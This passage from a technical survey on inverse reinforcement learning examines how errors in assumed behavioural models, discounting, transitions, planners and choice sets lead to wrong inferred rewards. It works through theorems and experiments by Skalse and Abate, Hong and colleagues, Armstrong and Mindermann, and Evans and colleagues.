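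Theorems 73 and 74 show that the error in the inferred reward can also be large. However small the error in the discount factor or the transitions, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is within a STARC distance ε of the truth for any ε below 0.5. The results about new environments give pairs of rewards that lead to the same behaviour but are almost 1 apart, which is the maximum distance. An observer would infer the same reward from both agents, and if that reward were always within ε of the truth, the two true rewards could be at most 2ε apart.

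As with new environments, these failures come from large rewards that cancel out under one discount factor or set of transitions but not under another. The observer has to restrict the inferred reward. Knowing that the agent's true reward is reasonable doesn't help, because for every true reward some distant one also fits the behaviour. If rewards can't depend on the next state, for example, next-state redistribution is impossible, and Theorems 62 and 73 may not apply.

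Even then, Theorem 57 applies. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and the wrong transitions recovers the full ranking only if the error changes the agent's behaviour as a different β would. Someone who overestimates how often the bus is on time takes it more often, rather than just choosing more or less randomly, and the observer concludes that they like the bus.

### Small changes in behaviour

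A model can always predict an agent's policy closely and still lead to an inaccurate inferred reward. Skalse and Abate call the agent's behaviour g a δ-perturbation of the model f if the policies f(R) and g(R) are within a distance δ of each other for every reward R. The inferred reward is within ε of the true reward for all such agents if and only if rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart under f (Theorem 71).

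To see why this condition is necessary, suppose that two rewards are more than ε apart but their policies under f are within δ. Let g be the same as f, except that it swaps these two policies. Then g is a δ-perturbation of f, but an observer who assumes f and watches an agent that follows g with either reward infers the other one. The condition is also sufficient. Suppose that any two rewards more than ε apart have policies more than δ apart under f. If the observer infers R′ for an agent with reward R, then f(R′) equals g(R), which is within δ of f(R), so R′ and R are at most ε apart.

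Theorem 72 shows that no continuous model passes this test for any ε below 1, and both noisy models are continuous. The proof uses the rewards cR and −cR, where R is any non-trivial reward. These rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1. As c shrinks, both rewards approach zero, the agent becomes almost indifferent, and a continuous model must produce almost the same policy for each reward.

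If we divide the rewards of the agent with three options by 100, it chooses the options 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0% of the time. Reversing the sign of every reward then changes these shares only to 33.0%, 33.4% and 33.6%. The observer would need about 17,500 choices before the difference in the first option's share was twice its standard error, and an equally small bias in the agent would completely reverse the inferred preferences. By contrast, a shift in the original agent's choices from 70%, 20% and 10% to 69%, 20% and 11% would move the inferred reward by a STARC distance of only 0.017.

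Skalse and Abate reply that rewards this close to zero are unlikely, both as the true reward of an agent and as the output of an algorithm. Their Theorem 84 shows that requiring every reward to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem. Adding the same large trivial reward to cR and −cR gives both the required size but leaves their rankings opposite.

The reply does work if the limits apply to what remains of the reward after removing shaping and redistribution. There must be an upper limit too, because an agent with very strong preferences rarely reveals how its worse options compare. With rewards of 0, −10 and −20, the agent departs from the first option about once in 22,000 choices. Swapping the rewards of the two worse options barely changes its behaviour but moves the reward by a STARC distance of 0.5. With both limits fixed, for any accepted error ε there is some δ > 0 that keeps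 the reward error within ε, because the noisy models map rewards continuously to policies and give different policies to rewards that rank policies differently.

Such a lower limit may be less realistic than the reply suggests. From behaviour, an observer can infer only the reward multiplied by β, so a reward near zero looks the same as a large reward with a lot of noise. A frightened patient who picks almost at random between two treatments may care a great deal about the outcome. The observer's inference is most fragile for decisions that people find hard, including some important ones.

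### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their setup, the observer infers the reward by choosing the parameters θ that make the recorded actions most likely. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's policy from the assumed one.

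The first result shows that a small error in the behavioural model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In any environment with continuous actions, and for any record of behaviour, there is an agent that differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model in every state and for every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the maximum possible. The recorded actions are also the agent's most likely ones, so an unlucky sample doesn't explain the error.

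In their example, the agent makes one choice, a number a between 0 and 1, and receives reward a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so a high θ favours high numbers. The agent is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is below 0.001 it is a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval. If the interval is a trillionth wide and surrounds 0.9, this bias affects fewer than one choice in a thousand. But an observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, and whose only data point is a choice of 0.9, infers a θ close to 1 when the true value is close to 0.

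Hong and colleagues point out that this construction is adversarial, since the bias sits exactly on the recorded actions. They prove a positive result under two conditions. A single θ* must fit the agent's behaviour best under the agent's true rule. For both the true and the assumed rule, the logarithm of each action's probability must also curve downwards as θ changes, at least as sharply as a parabola with some curvature c > 0. This second condition is strong log-concavity. It then follows that

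E‖θ_inferred − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(agent's policy ‖ assumed policy) ]

where the left side averages over possible records and the right side averages over the states the agent visits. If the model's divergence halves, so does the bound on the squared error.

A choice between two options shows how tight the bound is. Suppose the first option is better by θ = 1. A softmax agent would take it 73% of the time, but the real agent takes it 78% of the time. With plenty of data, the observer infers 1.27, for a squared error of 0.07. The curvature for this choice is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the first option. If the observer knows that θ lies between −3 and 3, then c is 0.045 and the bound is 0.28. If θ could be anywhere between −10 and 10, the bound is about 280, which is too large to be informative. The guarantee is useful only if the agent stays noisy over the whole range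 of rewards the observer considers.

Log-concavity requires that once raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues consider this assumption natural but give a simple navigation problem where it fails. Ordinary planning can cause such a failure. Suppose one road leads to a choice between a café worth 1 and a goal worth θ, and another leads to the goal half the time and to nothing otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the first road is better by 1 when θ = 0, by 0.5 when θ = 1 and by 1 when θ = 2. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the first road 73%, 62% and 73% of the time, respectively. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell whether the goal is worth nothing or twice as much as the café. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could infer a disastrously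 wrong reward without knowing it.

They also bound the model's divergence for two particular errors. With |A| actions and rewards no larger than R_max, a wrong discount factor gives a divergence of at most

2|A|R_max · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

and wrong transitions give at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference between the true and assumed probabilities, summed over next states. These bounds shrink to zero with the error, but slowly. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the first bound is 9.1. The divergence between always taking one of the five actions and choosing at random is only 1.6.

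### Experiments with simulated errors and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the inferred reward goes wrong gradually or suddenly as the model of the agent gets worse. In three gridworlds, the agent could walk to a distant goal worth an unknown θ > 1 or stop at a closer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. One set of simulated agents underestimated this risk, and another was too impatient, while the observer assumed a noisily optimal agent. In all three gridworlds, the error in θ grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the model's behaviour and the agent's. The same false belief about the world caused a larger error in θ in one gridworld than in the others, but it also changed the agent's behaviour more there, so divergence in behaviour predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

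The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft, and others had not finished learning to play.

In the test with people, ten volunteers played a version of the game with a limited set of actions, and Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The observer's model was a mixture of a near-optimal policy and the imitation policy. As the imitation policy's share increased, the inferred pad position became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

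This supports the hope that better models of people yield better reward estimates, but the conditions were favourable. Each experiment had only one unknown number, so different rewards were unlikely to explain the same behaviour. The improved models of the human players also moved directly towards the policy that generated the data. A researcher who adds one realistic bias to a model but leaves out another may not get closer to the truth.

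### Why the two sets of proofs disagree

The proofs don't contradict each other, because they use different measures of error. The near-indifferent agent from earlier has rewards of 0, −0.0125 and −0.0195. If an observer infers these rewards with their signs reversed, the squared distance from the truth is 0.002, which Hong and colleagues would count as a tiny error. But the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible, because every preference is backwards. Hong and colleagues note a similar split in work on Bayesian inference, where one study found that similar models can lead to opposite conclusions and another found that inference is stable under a different measure of distance between models.

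The right measure depends on how people will use the reward. If the scale is known and the agent is almost indifferent, inferring the reverse of its preferences does it almost no harm. If the scale is unknown, a small inferred reward may come from a confused agent with a lot at stake, and the direction of its preferences is what matters. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance for this reason.

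They also object that a single best-fitting reward rarely exists. Hong and colleagues assume that one does, which excludes the large cancelling rewards used in the theorems on discount factors and transitions. This assumption is reasonable when the observer knows the form of the reward and needs to estimate only a few numbers, like the position of a landing pad. Villin and colleagues rely on similar knowledge for their guarantee about agents with the wrong β. An observer who doesn't know what kinds of thing a person values can't rule out the cancelling rewards so easily.

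### Agents that change their minds

Assuming the wrong discount factor is a mild error compared with assuming the wrong form of discounting. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), often describes people better than exponential discounting, which weights it by γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home at any point 0.

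With k = 1, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying looks worthwhile. But once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in every situation.

Suppose this person replans at each step and chooses by a softmax with β = 1. They buy the membership 73% of the time, but once at the gym they exercise only 27% of the time. An observer who assumes exponential discounting, and knows that going home earns 0, infers that exercise isn't worth the effort. The observer can then explain the purchases only by assuming that paying is pleasant, and infers a reward of 1 for it. The true reward is −1. With the true rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, exercising would be worth 11 more than going home, so this agent also fails the Theorem 56 condition.

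Correcting the form of discounting doesn't fully solve the problem. A person who knows that their preferences will change could stick to the original plan, give in each time, or avoid the gym altogether because they expect to give in. Skalse and Abate define three behavioural models to cover the ways such an agent might choose. They prove that even with the right model, an observer generally can't determine the correct optimal policy from the behaviour of an agent that doesn't discount exponentially.

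### Options the agent did not have

All of these theorems assume that the observer knows which actions were available. Suppose an office worker values coffee 1 more than tea and chooses by a softmax with β = 1, but the coffee machine is broken on 80% of days. They drink coffee 73% of the time when it is available, which is 15% of the time overall. An observer who assumes the correct softmax but doesn't know about the machine infers that the worker values coffee 1.76 less than tea, which reverses the actual preference.

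Overlooking an option can do less damage. If the worker could also have juice and the observer leaves it out of the analysis, the observer still infers the right gap between coffee and tea, because of Luce's axiom. But this holds only for comparisons within a single choice. If the commuter goes to South station for a third train the observer doesn't know about, the observer will attribute that train's appeal to the two trains it does know about, or to the ride south.

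Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied such errors in 2020 and called them choice set misspecification. Skalse and Abate report that this work showed the consequences are sometimes catastrophic. A more accurate model of how people choose wouldn't prevent the mistake about the coffee, because the observer is wrong about the office, not the worker.

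## Proofs about unknown planning: what can be inferred when the agent's limits are not known

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, proved that an agent's behaviour alone is not enough to learn both what it wants and how it makes decisions. An observer might try to learn both from behaviour because any assumed model of the agent might be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call the agent's actual procedure for turning a reward into a policy, including all its biases and limits, its planner.

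Their observer already knows the environment and the agent's complete policy π, so it would learn nothing more by watching the agent. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the p that outputs π for every reward. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward unless the observer knows something about the planner.

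An assistant can't protect itself against this ignorance by acting cautiously. A policy's value under −R is the negative of its value under R. The assistant's losses under the two rewards, each measured against the best policy for that reward, therefore add up to the difference in value between the best and worst policies under R. At least one of the losses must be half that difference or more. Both rewards are compatible with what the observer saw, so the observations don't reduce this risk.

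### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate planner-reward pairs that can be built for any policy, including that of the commuter who always goes south and boards the fast train.

In the first, the reward is zero and the planner outputs the observed policy whatever the reward is, so the commuter goes south despite having no preferences.

The second uses the earlier reward of 1 for whatever the commuter does in each state and 0 for everything else. Its planner is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

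The third pair reverses both parts of the second. The reward is −1 for whatever the commuter does, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. This commuter hates the south line and the fast train and gets every decision wrong, so an assistant that believed this would send the commuter north.

The same reversal works on any planner-reward pair (p, R), including the true one. Let −p be the planner defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so an agent with planner −p and reward −R behaves exactly like the original agent. If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational.

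Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, although it can identify the reward of an agent whose planner is known. If the rail company closes the fast train, the reversed pair predicts the same new route as the true pair. The planner that ignores rewards also still fits, with a longer list of which action to take in each situation. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records, but the person prefers a different action in each. Any procedure's chances of naming the right action in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however many records it has. The proof applies only if the records are identical in both worlds, so it doesn't show that learning someone's preferences is impossible.

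### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that choosing a simple explanation, as scientists usually do among the endless theories that fit their data, doesn't single out the true planner and reward. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

The shortest program that outputs a compatible pair can be extended to compute the policy π by applying the pair's planner to its reward. A few more lines turn π into a planner that ignores its input, paired with a reward of zero. A few different lines turn π into a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, paired with a greedy planner. If these additions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. By the same reasoning, reversing a pair changes its complexity by at most c bits.

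This depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single symbol 0 could stand for the true pair. The proof assumes a reasonable language, in which operations like adding a minus sign are short.

Even then, a pair within c bits of the simplest pair may be much less probable than the simplest. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. If the true pair were the simplest one that generates the policy, it could therefore be more probable than the first two degenerate pairs. Ruling this out requires the true pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture.

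They argue for this by pointing to how much a true account of someone's biases would have to specify. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A true planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle involving gambles, their answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

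This shows that the true pair is complex, but a real person's policy is complex too. The conjecture holds only if some shorter program produces the same behaviour without representing what the person wants. If people's brains compare the values of options, the shortest program might do so too. I find the conjecture plausible, but the argument for it is much weaker than the proofs around it.

The problem of reversed signs is harder to avoid. Engineers often write programs that minimise some quantity C. Such a program could describe a competent agent that wants C to be low or a hopelessly incompetent one that wants C to be high. The program's length can't show which description is right, because the program is the same in both cases.

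Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't help, because the degenerate pairs can run about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a new pair could combine the first two by using one in half of the states and the other in the rest.

### Choosing a planner instead of a reward

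The noisy models rule out a reward of zero because they fix the planner. The table shows four explanations of an agent that takes three options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. In each case, an assistant treats the inferred reward as the agent's true reward and chooses the best option for the agent.

| Planner | Rewards of the three options | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 1 | 0, −1.25, −1.95 | First |
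| Softmax with β = −1 | 0, 1.25, 1.95 | Third |
| Chooses in proportion to reward | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | First |
| Always 70%, 20%, 10% | 0, 0, 0, or anything else | Any |

The softmax formula also works with a negative β, so requiring β to be positive is an assumption about the agent. The last row is the extreme case of an agent whose default policy matches its behaviour. An observer who assumes the planner in the first row has ruled out the other three before seeing any choices, and the accuracy of the inferred reward then depends on whether that planner is correct.

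In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative because they determine which choices count as mistakes. Suppose a person buys a product only after seeing a manipulative advert. The advert may have made them value the product, or it may have overridden their judgement without making them value it more. Both accounts predict the same purchases, but an assistant that believed the first would be willing to show more adverts.

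### Assuming that people are roughly rational

One reply is that nobody seriously believes perfectly anti-rational people exist, so an observer can exclude them. The essay *Future directions for ambitious value learning* points out that people easily tell rational from anti-rational behaviour, and suggests that they may have built-in assumptions about how actions relate to preferences. A commenter on the essay proposes that we understand others by simulating them with our own, similar brains, which would explain why we find it harder to infer the goals of people whose brains work unusually.

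Even this assumption is hard to support with independent evidence. An agent's survival is evidence that it doesn't get every decision wrong only if the observer already assumes that the agent values survival. Under the reversed reward, the agent should want to starve, so surviving would be a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong also consider treating human biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. This could give a prior over planners, but it would require human goals to roughly match what evolution selected for, and they don't.

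I think an observer should make the assumption anyway. It takes very little information to specify and removes the most dangerous errors, but it leaves open how the agent falls short of perfect rationality. In a podcast interview, Rohin Shah said that a useful model must give every action a reasonable probability and give better actions a higher one (Filan, 2020). He considers the Boltzmann-rational model a sensible choice if that is all the observer knows. But if a person makes the same mistake every time, an observer using this model has to treat the mistake as something the person wanted.

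Considering more possible planners helps account for particular mistakes. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred where simulated agents wanted to eat while considering six planners, some of which let a nearby doughnut shop divert them from their plans. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this success is unsurprising because the list contained no anti-rational planners. Even with only six planners, some of the conclusions were that either the agent's choices were very noisy or it failed to foresee its own temptations. The behaviour narrowed down the combinations of planner and reward, but not the planner or the reward separately.

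### Learning the planner where the reward is known

Armstrong's *Reward learning summary* states the converse problem, that an observer can't learn anything about the planner without assumptions about the reward. This suggests learning the planner in situations where the reward is known and then using it elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents.

With real people, the known reward could be lottery tickets. Filan notes that, for someone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth twice as much as one, whatever the prize is worth to them. Suppose someone picks two tickets over one 73% of the time. The softmax rule then predicts that they will pick three over one 88% of the time. If they do so only 80% of the time, the softmax is wrong for this person, and the experimenter has learned something about their planner that no amount of behaviour with unknown rewards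 could have shown.

This still assumes that the person weighs small probabilities correctly, which is an assumption about the planner. It also assumes that the planner stays the same when the person goes from choosing tickets to choosing a career. Shah told Filan that he couldn't formally define "the same planner", because a single planner can contain a rule to behave one way with tickets and another way with careers. In practice, his team used one neural network for all the tasks and relied on its tendency to learn simple rules. Simplicity is more useful here than in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the known rewards have already ruled out many planners. For example, if the experimenter moves the prize from one button to another and the person follows it, a planner that ignores rewards fits only if it has a separate rule for each position of the prize.

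### Speech, response times and brains

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, what people say they want is just more behaviour, and the reversed pair explains it too, since an anti-rational person who hates coffee asks for coffee. Speech becomes evidence of preferences only if the observer assumes that people mostly tell the truth about them. A single sincere sentence could then rule out all three degenerate pairs. It would not settle cases where words and actions conflict, such as when someone says they want to exercise but watches television instead. The essay on value learning suggests assuming that speech and actions should mostly agree, with rules for resolving conflicts, but its author knew of no work that had tried to resolve them.

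Response times also provide evidence about preferences. In *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove that if response times satisfy a simple condition, choices reveal preferences without any assumption about the noise distribution. The earlier agent had a hidden shock to option A of either 1.5 or −3.5, and it made the same choices whether A was worse by 1.4 or better by 3.4. Suppose it decides faster when the total difference between the options, including the shock, is larger. If A is worse by 1.4, the difference is 0.1 when the agent chooses A and 4.9 when it chooses B, so it chooses A slowly and B quickly. If A is better by 3.4, it chooses A quickly and B slowly, so response times distinguish the two cases.

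Response times can also separate how much an agent cares from how carefully it chooses. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence for two options builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of them. Let v be the average speed at which evidence builds up for the better option, and a the distance to each threshold. With noise of a fixed size, the agent picks the better option with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

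The choice probabilities follow a softmax in which v is the difference in value and 2a is β. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that the model reduces to the softmax for an observer who ignores the times. The average decision time is (a/v) tanh(av). Someone with v = 0.5 and a = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time and takes 0.92 seconds on average. Someone with v = 1 and a = 0.5 also picks it 73% of the time but takes only 0.23 seconds. The second person's preference is twice as strong, but they choose less carefully, so the two people's choices look the same.

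All this assumes that evidence builds up towards the option the agent prefers. A reversed agent, whose evidence builds up towards the worse option, would have the same response times, so response times indicate how strong a preference is but not its direction. A choice can also be slow for reasons other than a weak preference, such as distraction or a long description to read. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to learn the strength of preferences, treats the relationship between the two as complex.

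An observer could instead look at how the agent computes its choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that beats almost anything he could hold, though he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and have judged Bob's hand from the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign of strong cards. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a program, the observer could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. But the observer would still have to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that, and a brain's variables have no labels at all.

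### Agents that are still learning

Another approach is to assume only that an agent learns to choose well. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider agents whose regret, the total loss so far, shrinks to zero when averaged over the number of steps.

An assistant that copies such an agent's last action does almost as well as the agent. If the agent's regret after T steps is at most f(T) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the assistant loses at most 1 + f(T). With several states, it copies the last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

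The proof that an observer can't generally recover such an agent's rewards uses an agent that always takes its first action. With three actions, this agent has no regret whether the rewards are 1, 0 and 0 or all a third. These two sets of rewards are 0.82 apart, so whatever the observer guesses, its error averages at least 0.41 per step for one of them, and the total error grows in proportion to time. This is the zero-reward degeneracy with a constant reward in place of zero.

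An agent that is still learning has to try the worse options before it can reject them. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that whether these early mistakes are informative depends on how the agent explores. For example, one agent picks options at random for a fixed period and then always takes the one that did best. Its average regret vanishes, but its choices contain no information about how much worse the other options were.

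Other learners reveal much more if the observer knows their algorithm. A common algorithm adds a bonus of √(2 log T / n) to each option's average reward so far, where T is the number of rounds and n is how often it has tried the option, and then takes the option with the highest sum. When it switches between two options, their sums must be nearly equal, so the difference in average reward is about equal to the difference in bonuses. If it has tried one option 9,000 times and the other 1,000 times out of 10,000 rounds, the bonuses are 0.045 and 0.136, and the first option is better by about 0.09. An observer who wrongly thought the bonuses were half as large would infer a difference of about 0.045.

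Guo and colleagues also prove that, for any learner, the worst-case error in an option's inferred reward can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries that option. An observer can therefore find out less about bad options when the learner is better at avoiding them.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) aims to recover what the learner currently believes about the options, even if those beliefs are false. In one version of the model, the learner's choice probabilities depend on its estimate of each option's value and its uncertainty about that estimate. If it chooses three options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and is equally uncertain about all of them, with a standard deviation of 1, it believes the first is better than the second by 1.37 and better than the third by 1.81. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same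 choices imply gaps of only 0.14 and 0.18. The observer can calculate the uncertainty from the record of choices, but only if it knows the learner's prior uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are. As the learner settles on one option, small errors in the observer's estimates of the choice probabilities produce ever larger errors in the inferred gaps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also bound the observer's error for their softmax learner, whose value estimates converge to the true values. If the total error in the learner's estimates grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks to zero. But the bound is divided by the probability of the agent's rarest action. For an agent with β = 1 and rewards of 0, −10 and −20, that probability is about two in a billion, which makes the bound too large to be useful in practice.

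They compare three goals for the observer: finding the best actions, predicting the softmax policy that the true reward would produce, and recovering the values themselves. For an agent known only to have vanishing regret, they prove that the first is possible and the other two are not. For a learner that converges to a Boltzmann policy, they prove that the observer can recover the values, but only conjecture guarantees for the other two goals. The pattern is the same with one state or many. With a single state, accurate values lead to good actions, because if every value is off by at most ε, the action that looks best is worth at most 2ε less than the true best. They conjecture that the total loss also has a bound that doesn't depend on the rarest action.

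The positive result therefore comes from assuming a particular planner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that perfect Boltzmann choice is not boundedly rational, since it requires perfect value estimates, and they leave learners with more human-like limits to future work.

### Agents that no single reward fits

So far the agent has had a true reward, even if the observer couldn't find it, but some agents may not have one. Suppose a person choosing between flats picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and C over A 73% of the time. Under a softmax with β = 1, A would have to be worth about 1 more than B, B about 1 more than C, and C about 1 more than A, which is impossible.

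If the observer has seen each comparison equally often, the best-fitting softmax gives all three flats the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. The observer would conclude that the person is indifferent, although the person clearly prefers one flat in each pair.

But if the observer never asks the person to choose between A and C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the other two comparisons perfectly. They predict that the person would pick A over C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 27%. Leaving out one of the other comparisons instead would rank B or C first. An assistant that decides which choices to offer could therefore arrive at any of three rankings and see no sign of a problem.

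A person can have circular preferences without being careless. Suppose they are choosing between flats, care about rent, size and commute, and tend to pick whichever flat is better on two of the three. From best to worst, the flats rank A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on size; and C, A, B on commute. Then A beats B on rent and commute, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and commute. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues more generally that a rational person with several competing goals looks boundedly rational when forced to choose between options they can't compare. The apparent noise then varies from pair to pair, but the softmax uses the same β for every pair.

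An observer who sees all three comparisons can tell that the softmax doesn't fit. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, for any reward there is some planner that would produce this cycle of choices. An assistant that has to rent one flat for this person must still decide whether one of the three preferences is a mistake, and if so, which one.

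## Experiments with simulated agents whose true reward is known

The proofs establish worst cases and exact conditions, but they don't show how wrong an observer would be about a particular kind of agent. Researchers can measure this error by simulating the agent. They choose its reward and a limitation, such as short foresight, and compute its behaviour. They then infer the reward from that behaviour under several behavioural models and compare each estimate with the true reward.

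Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain why real people can't easily replace simulated agents in these experiments. Experimenters can't set the mixture of biases a person has, and nobody knows a person's true reward. Asking people for it doesn't solve the problem, because the same biases may affect their answers.

A simulation can therefore show how badly a model errs in inferring the reward of an agent with a given limitation, but not whether people have that limitation. Observing people's actions may not settle this either. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers agents that choose repeatedly among options with random payoffs. An observer who sees only their actions cannot reliably distinguish an agent that misperceives its payoffs from an unbiased agent that actually receives the payoffs the first one perceives.

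### Random and systematic error

An agent that values option A at 1 more than option B and chooses by a softmax with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time. If its attention lapses a fifth of the time and it then picks at random, it picks A 68% of the time. An observer who assumes the same softmax without lapses infers a gap of 0.78, which is too small but has the right sign.

Suppose instead that the agent has no lapses but always undervalues A by 2, perhaps because A's benefits come after its planning horizon. It chooses A only 27% of the time, and the observer infers that A is worth 1 less than B. More data makes the observer more certain of this preference, which the agent doesn't have. The standard error of the inferred gap falls from 0.23 after 100 choices to 0.02 after 10,000.

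The lapses are random errors, while the undervaluation is systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same contrast in supervised learning, where neural networks often perform well despite a lot of random error in their training labels, but standard training does not remove an error that is always in the same direction.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias is also dangerous, because an observer who blames hyperbolic discounting might decide that the student enjoys writing through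 the night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

### A lapse that looks like a preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) simulates agents looking for a meal in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The agents choose by softmax, but they may discount hyperbolically or have false beliefs about which places are open. A naive hyperbolic discounter expects to stick to its plan, while a sophisticated one foresees that it will change its mind.

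Suppose Alice is naive and divides the value of a meal t steps away by 1 + t. A doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the café is worth 10. At the start, the nearer doughnut branch is four steps away and worth 1.2, the other branch is five steps away and worth 1.0, and the café is seven steps away and worth 1.25. She sets out for the café, but her route passes the second doughnut branch. One step from its door, the doughnut is worth 3 and the café, now three steps away, is worth 2.5, so she goes in for the doughnut.

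An observer who assumes noisy optimality sees Alice end up with a doughnut and infers that she prefers doughnuts. Her route is evidence against that, since someone who wanted a doughnut from the start would have gone to the nearer branch, but this observer can only explain the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues gave their own observer three trips by one agent: two to the doughnut shop and one to the café, by a long route that avoided the tempting branch. The observer considered many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. An observer that ruled out time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise, which also made its predictions of later trips vague.

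The experiment shows that the two models can lead to opposite conclusions from the same three trips. It is weaker evidence about which conclusion is right, because Evans and colleagues judged the answers by asking people. Of 50 people who saw the trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a stated margin of 7 points, so an even split is within the margin. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

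The paper's other examples show that one route can have several explanations. If the noodle shop is closed, the long route to the café might mean that the agent wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. When people knew nothing about the agent's earlier choices, they favoured explanations like this over temptation, and so did the simulated observer. Temptation explains the route only if the values fall in a narrow range. The café must be worth more than 9.6 to Alice, or she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut branch, and less than 12, or she would have walked past the second branch.

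### Six agents, with and without noise

Evans and colleagues had to know which biases to include. Skalse and Abate contrast this with learning the behavioural model from data, which Shah and colleagues pioneered. Shah and colleagues used random 14-by-14 gridworlds in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards and moves sometimes slipped sideways. They simulated one optimal agent and five with limitations: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent that planned only a few steps ahead, an overconfident agent that overestimated the probability of a move's most likely outcome, and an underconfident agent that underestimated it.

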